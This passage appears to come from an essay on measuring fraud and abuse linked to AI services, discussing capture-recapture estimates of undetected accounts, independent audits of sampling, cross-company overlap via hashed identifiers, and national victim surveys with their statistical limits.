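total ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

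The two methods together found 1,400 accounts, so about 3,600 would remain undetected. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an account more likely to be on the other. Careless abusers are probably easier for both methods to catch, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. But even a low estimate of what the company missed would be more informative than a count of bans.

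Outsiders need a reason to trust such figures. Facebook set a partial precedent by giving an outside advisory group confidential details of how it sampled, labelled and measured violations, as it described in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). An auditor of an AI service would ideally draw the sample as well as review the method, because a company that chooses which conversations to examine can make its service look safer than it is.

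### Shared identifiers and surveys of victims

Adding up audits of single companies would still count some attackers more than once. If one company bans 10,000 groups and another bans 4,000, the number of different groups could be anything from 10,000 to 14,000. To find out how many groups appear on both lists, the companies would need shared identifiers, such as scrambled versions of phone numbers or payment details. Companies already use hashes to match abuse images in this way. Cryptographic methods can calculate the size of the overlap without either company revealing its whole list. But an attacker who uses a new phone number and card for each company would still be counted once at each.

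Victim surveys could capture harm from every model, including those that run on private machines. A government statistics office could ask a random sample of adults whether they had lost money to fraud in the past year, how much they had lost, and how the fraudster had contacted them. If 1% of adults had lost money, a survey of 10,000 would find about 100 victims and estimate that share to within about a fifth of its value. The survey would include people who never told the police or a bank.

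Losses are harder to estimate than the number of victims because a few people lose far more than the rest. In a survey of 10,000 people in a country of 250 million adults, each respondent represents 25,000 people. A respondent who mistakenly reported losing $1 million would add $25 billion to the national estimate. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking large claims against bank records and publishing the median loss as well as the total.

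Victims usually can't tell whether AI wrote the message that fooled them, so a survey wouldn't show how much fraud AI caused. An annual survey would at least show whether fraud was growing as AI got cheaper. Researchers could look for AI's contribution by comparing kinds of fraud that depend heavily on writing, such as romance scams, with kinds that don't, such as card skimming. If losses from the first group rose much faster, AI would be a plausible cause, though a change in where people spend their time online could have the same effect.
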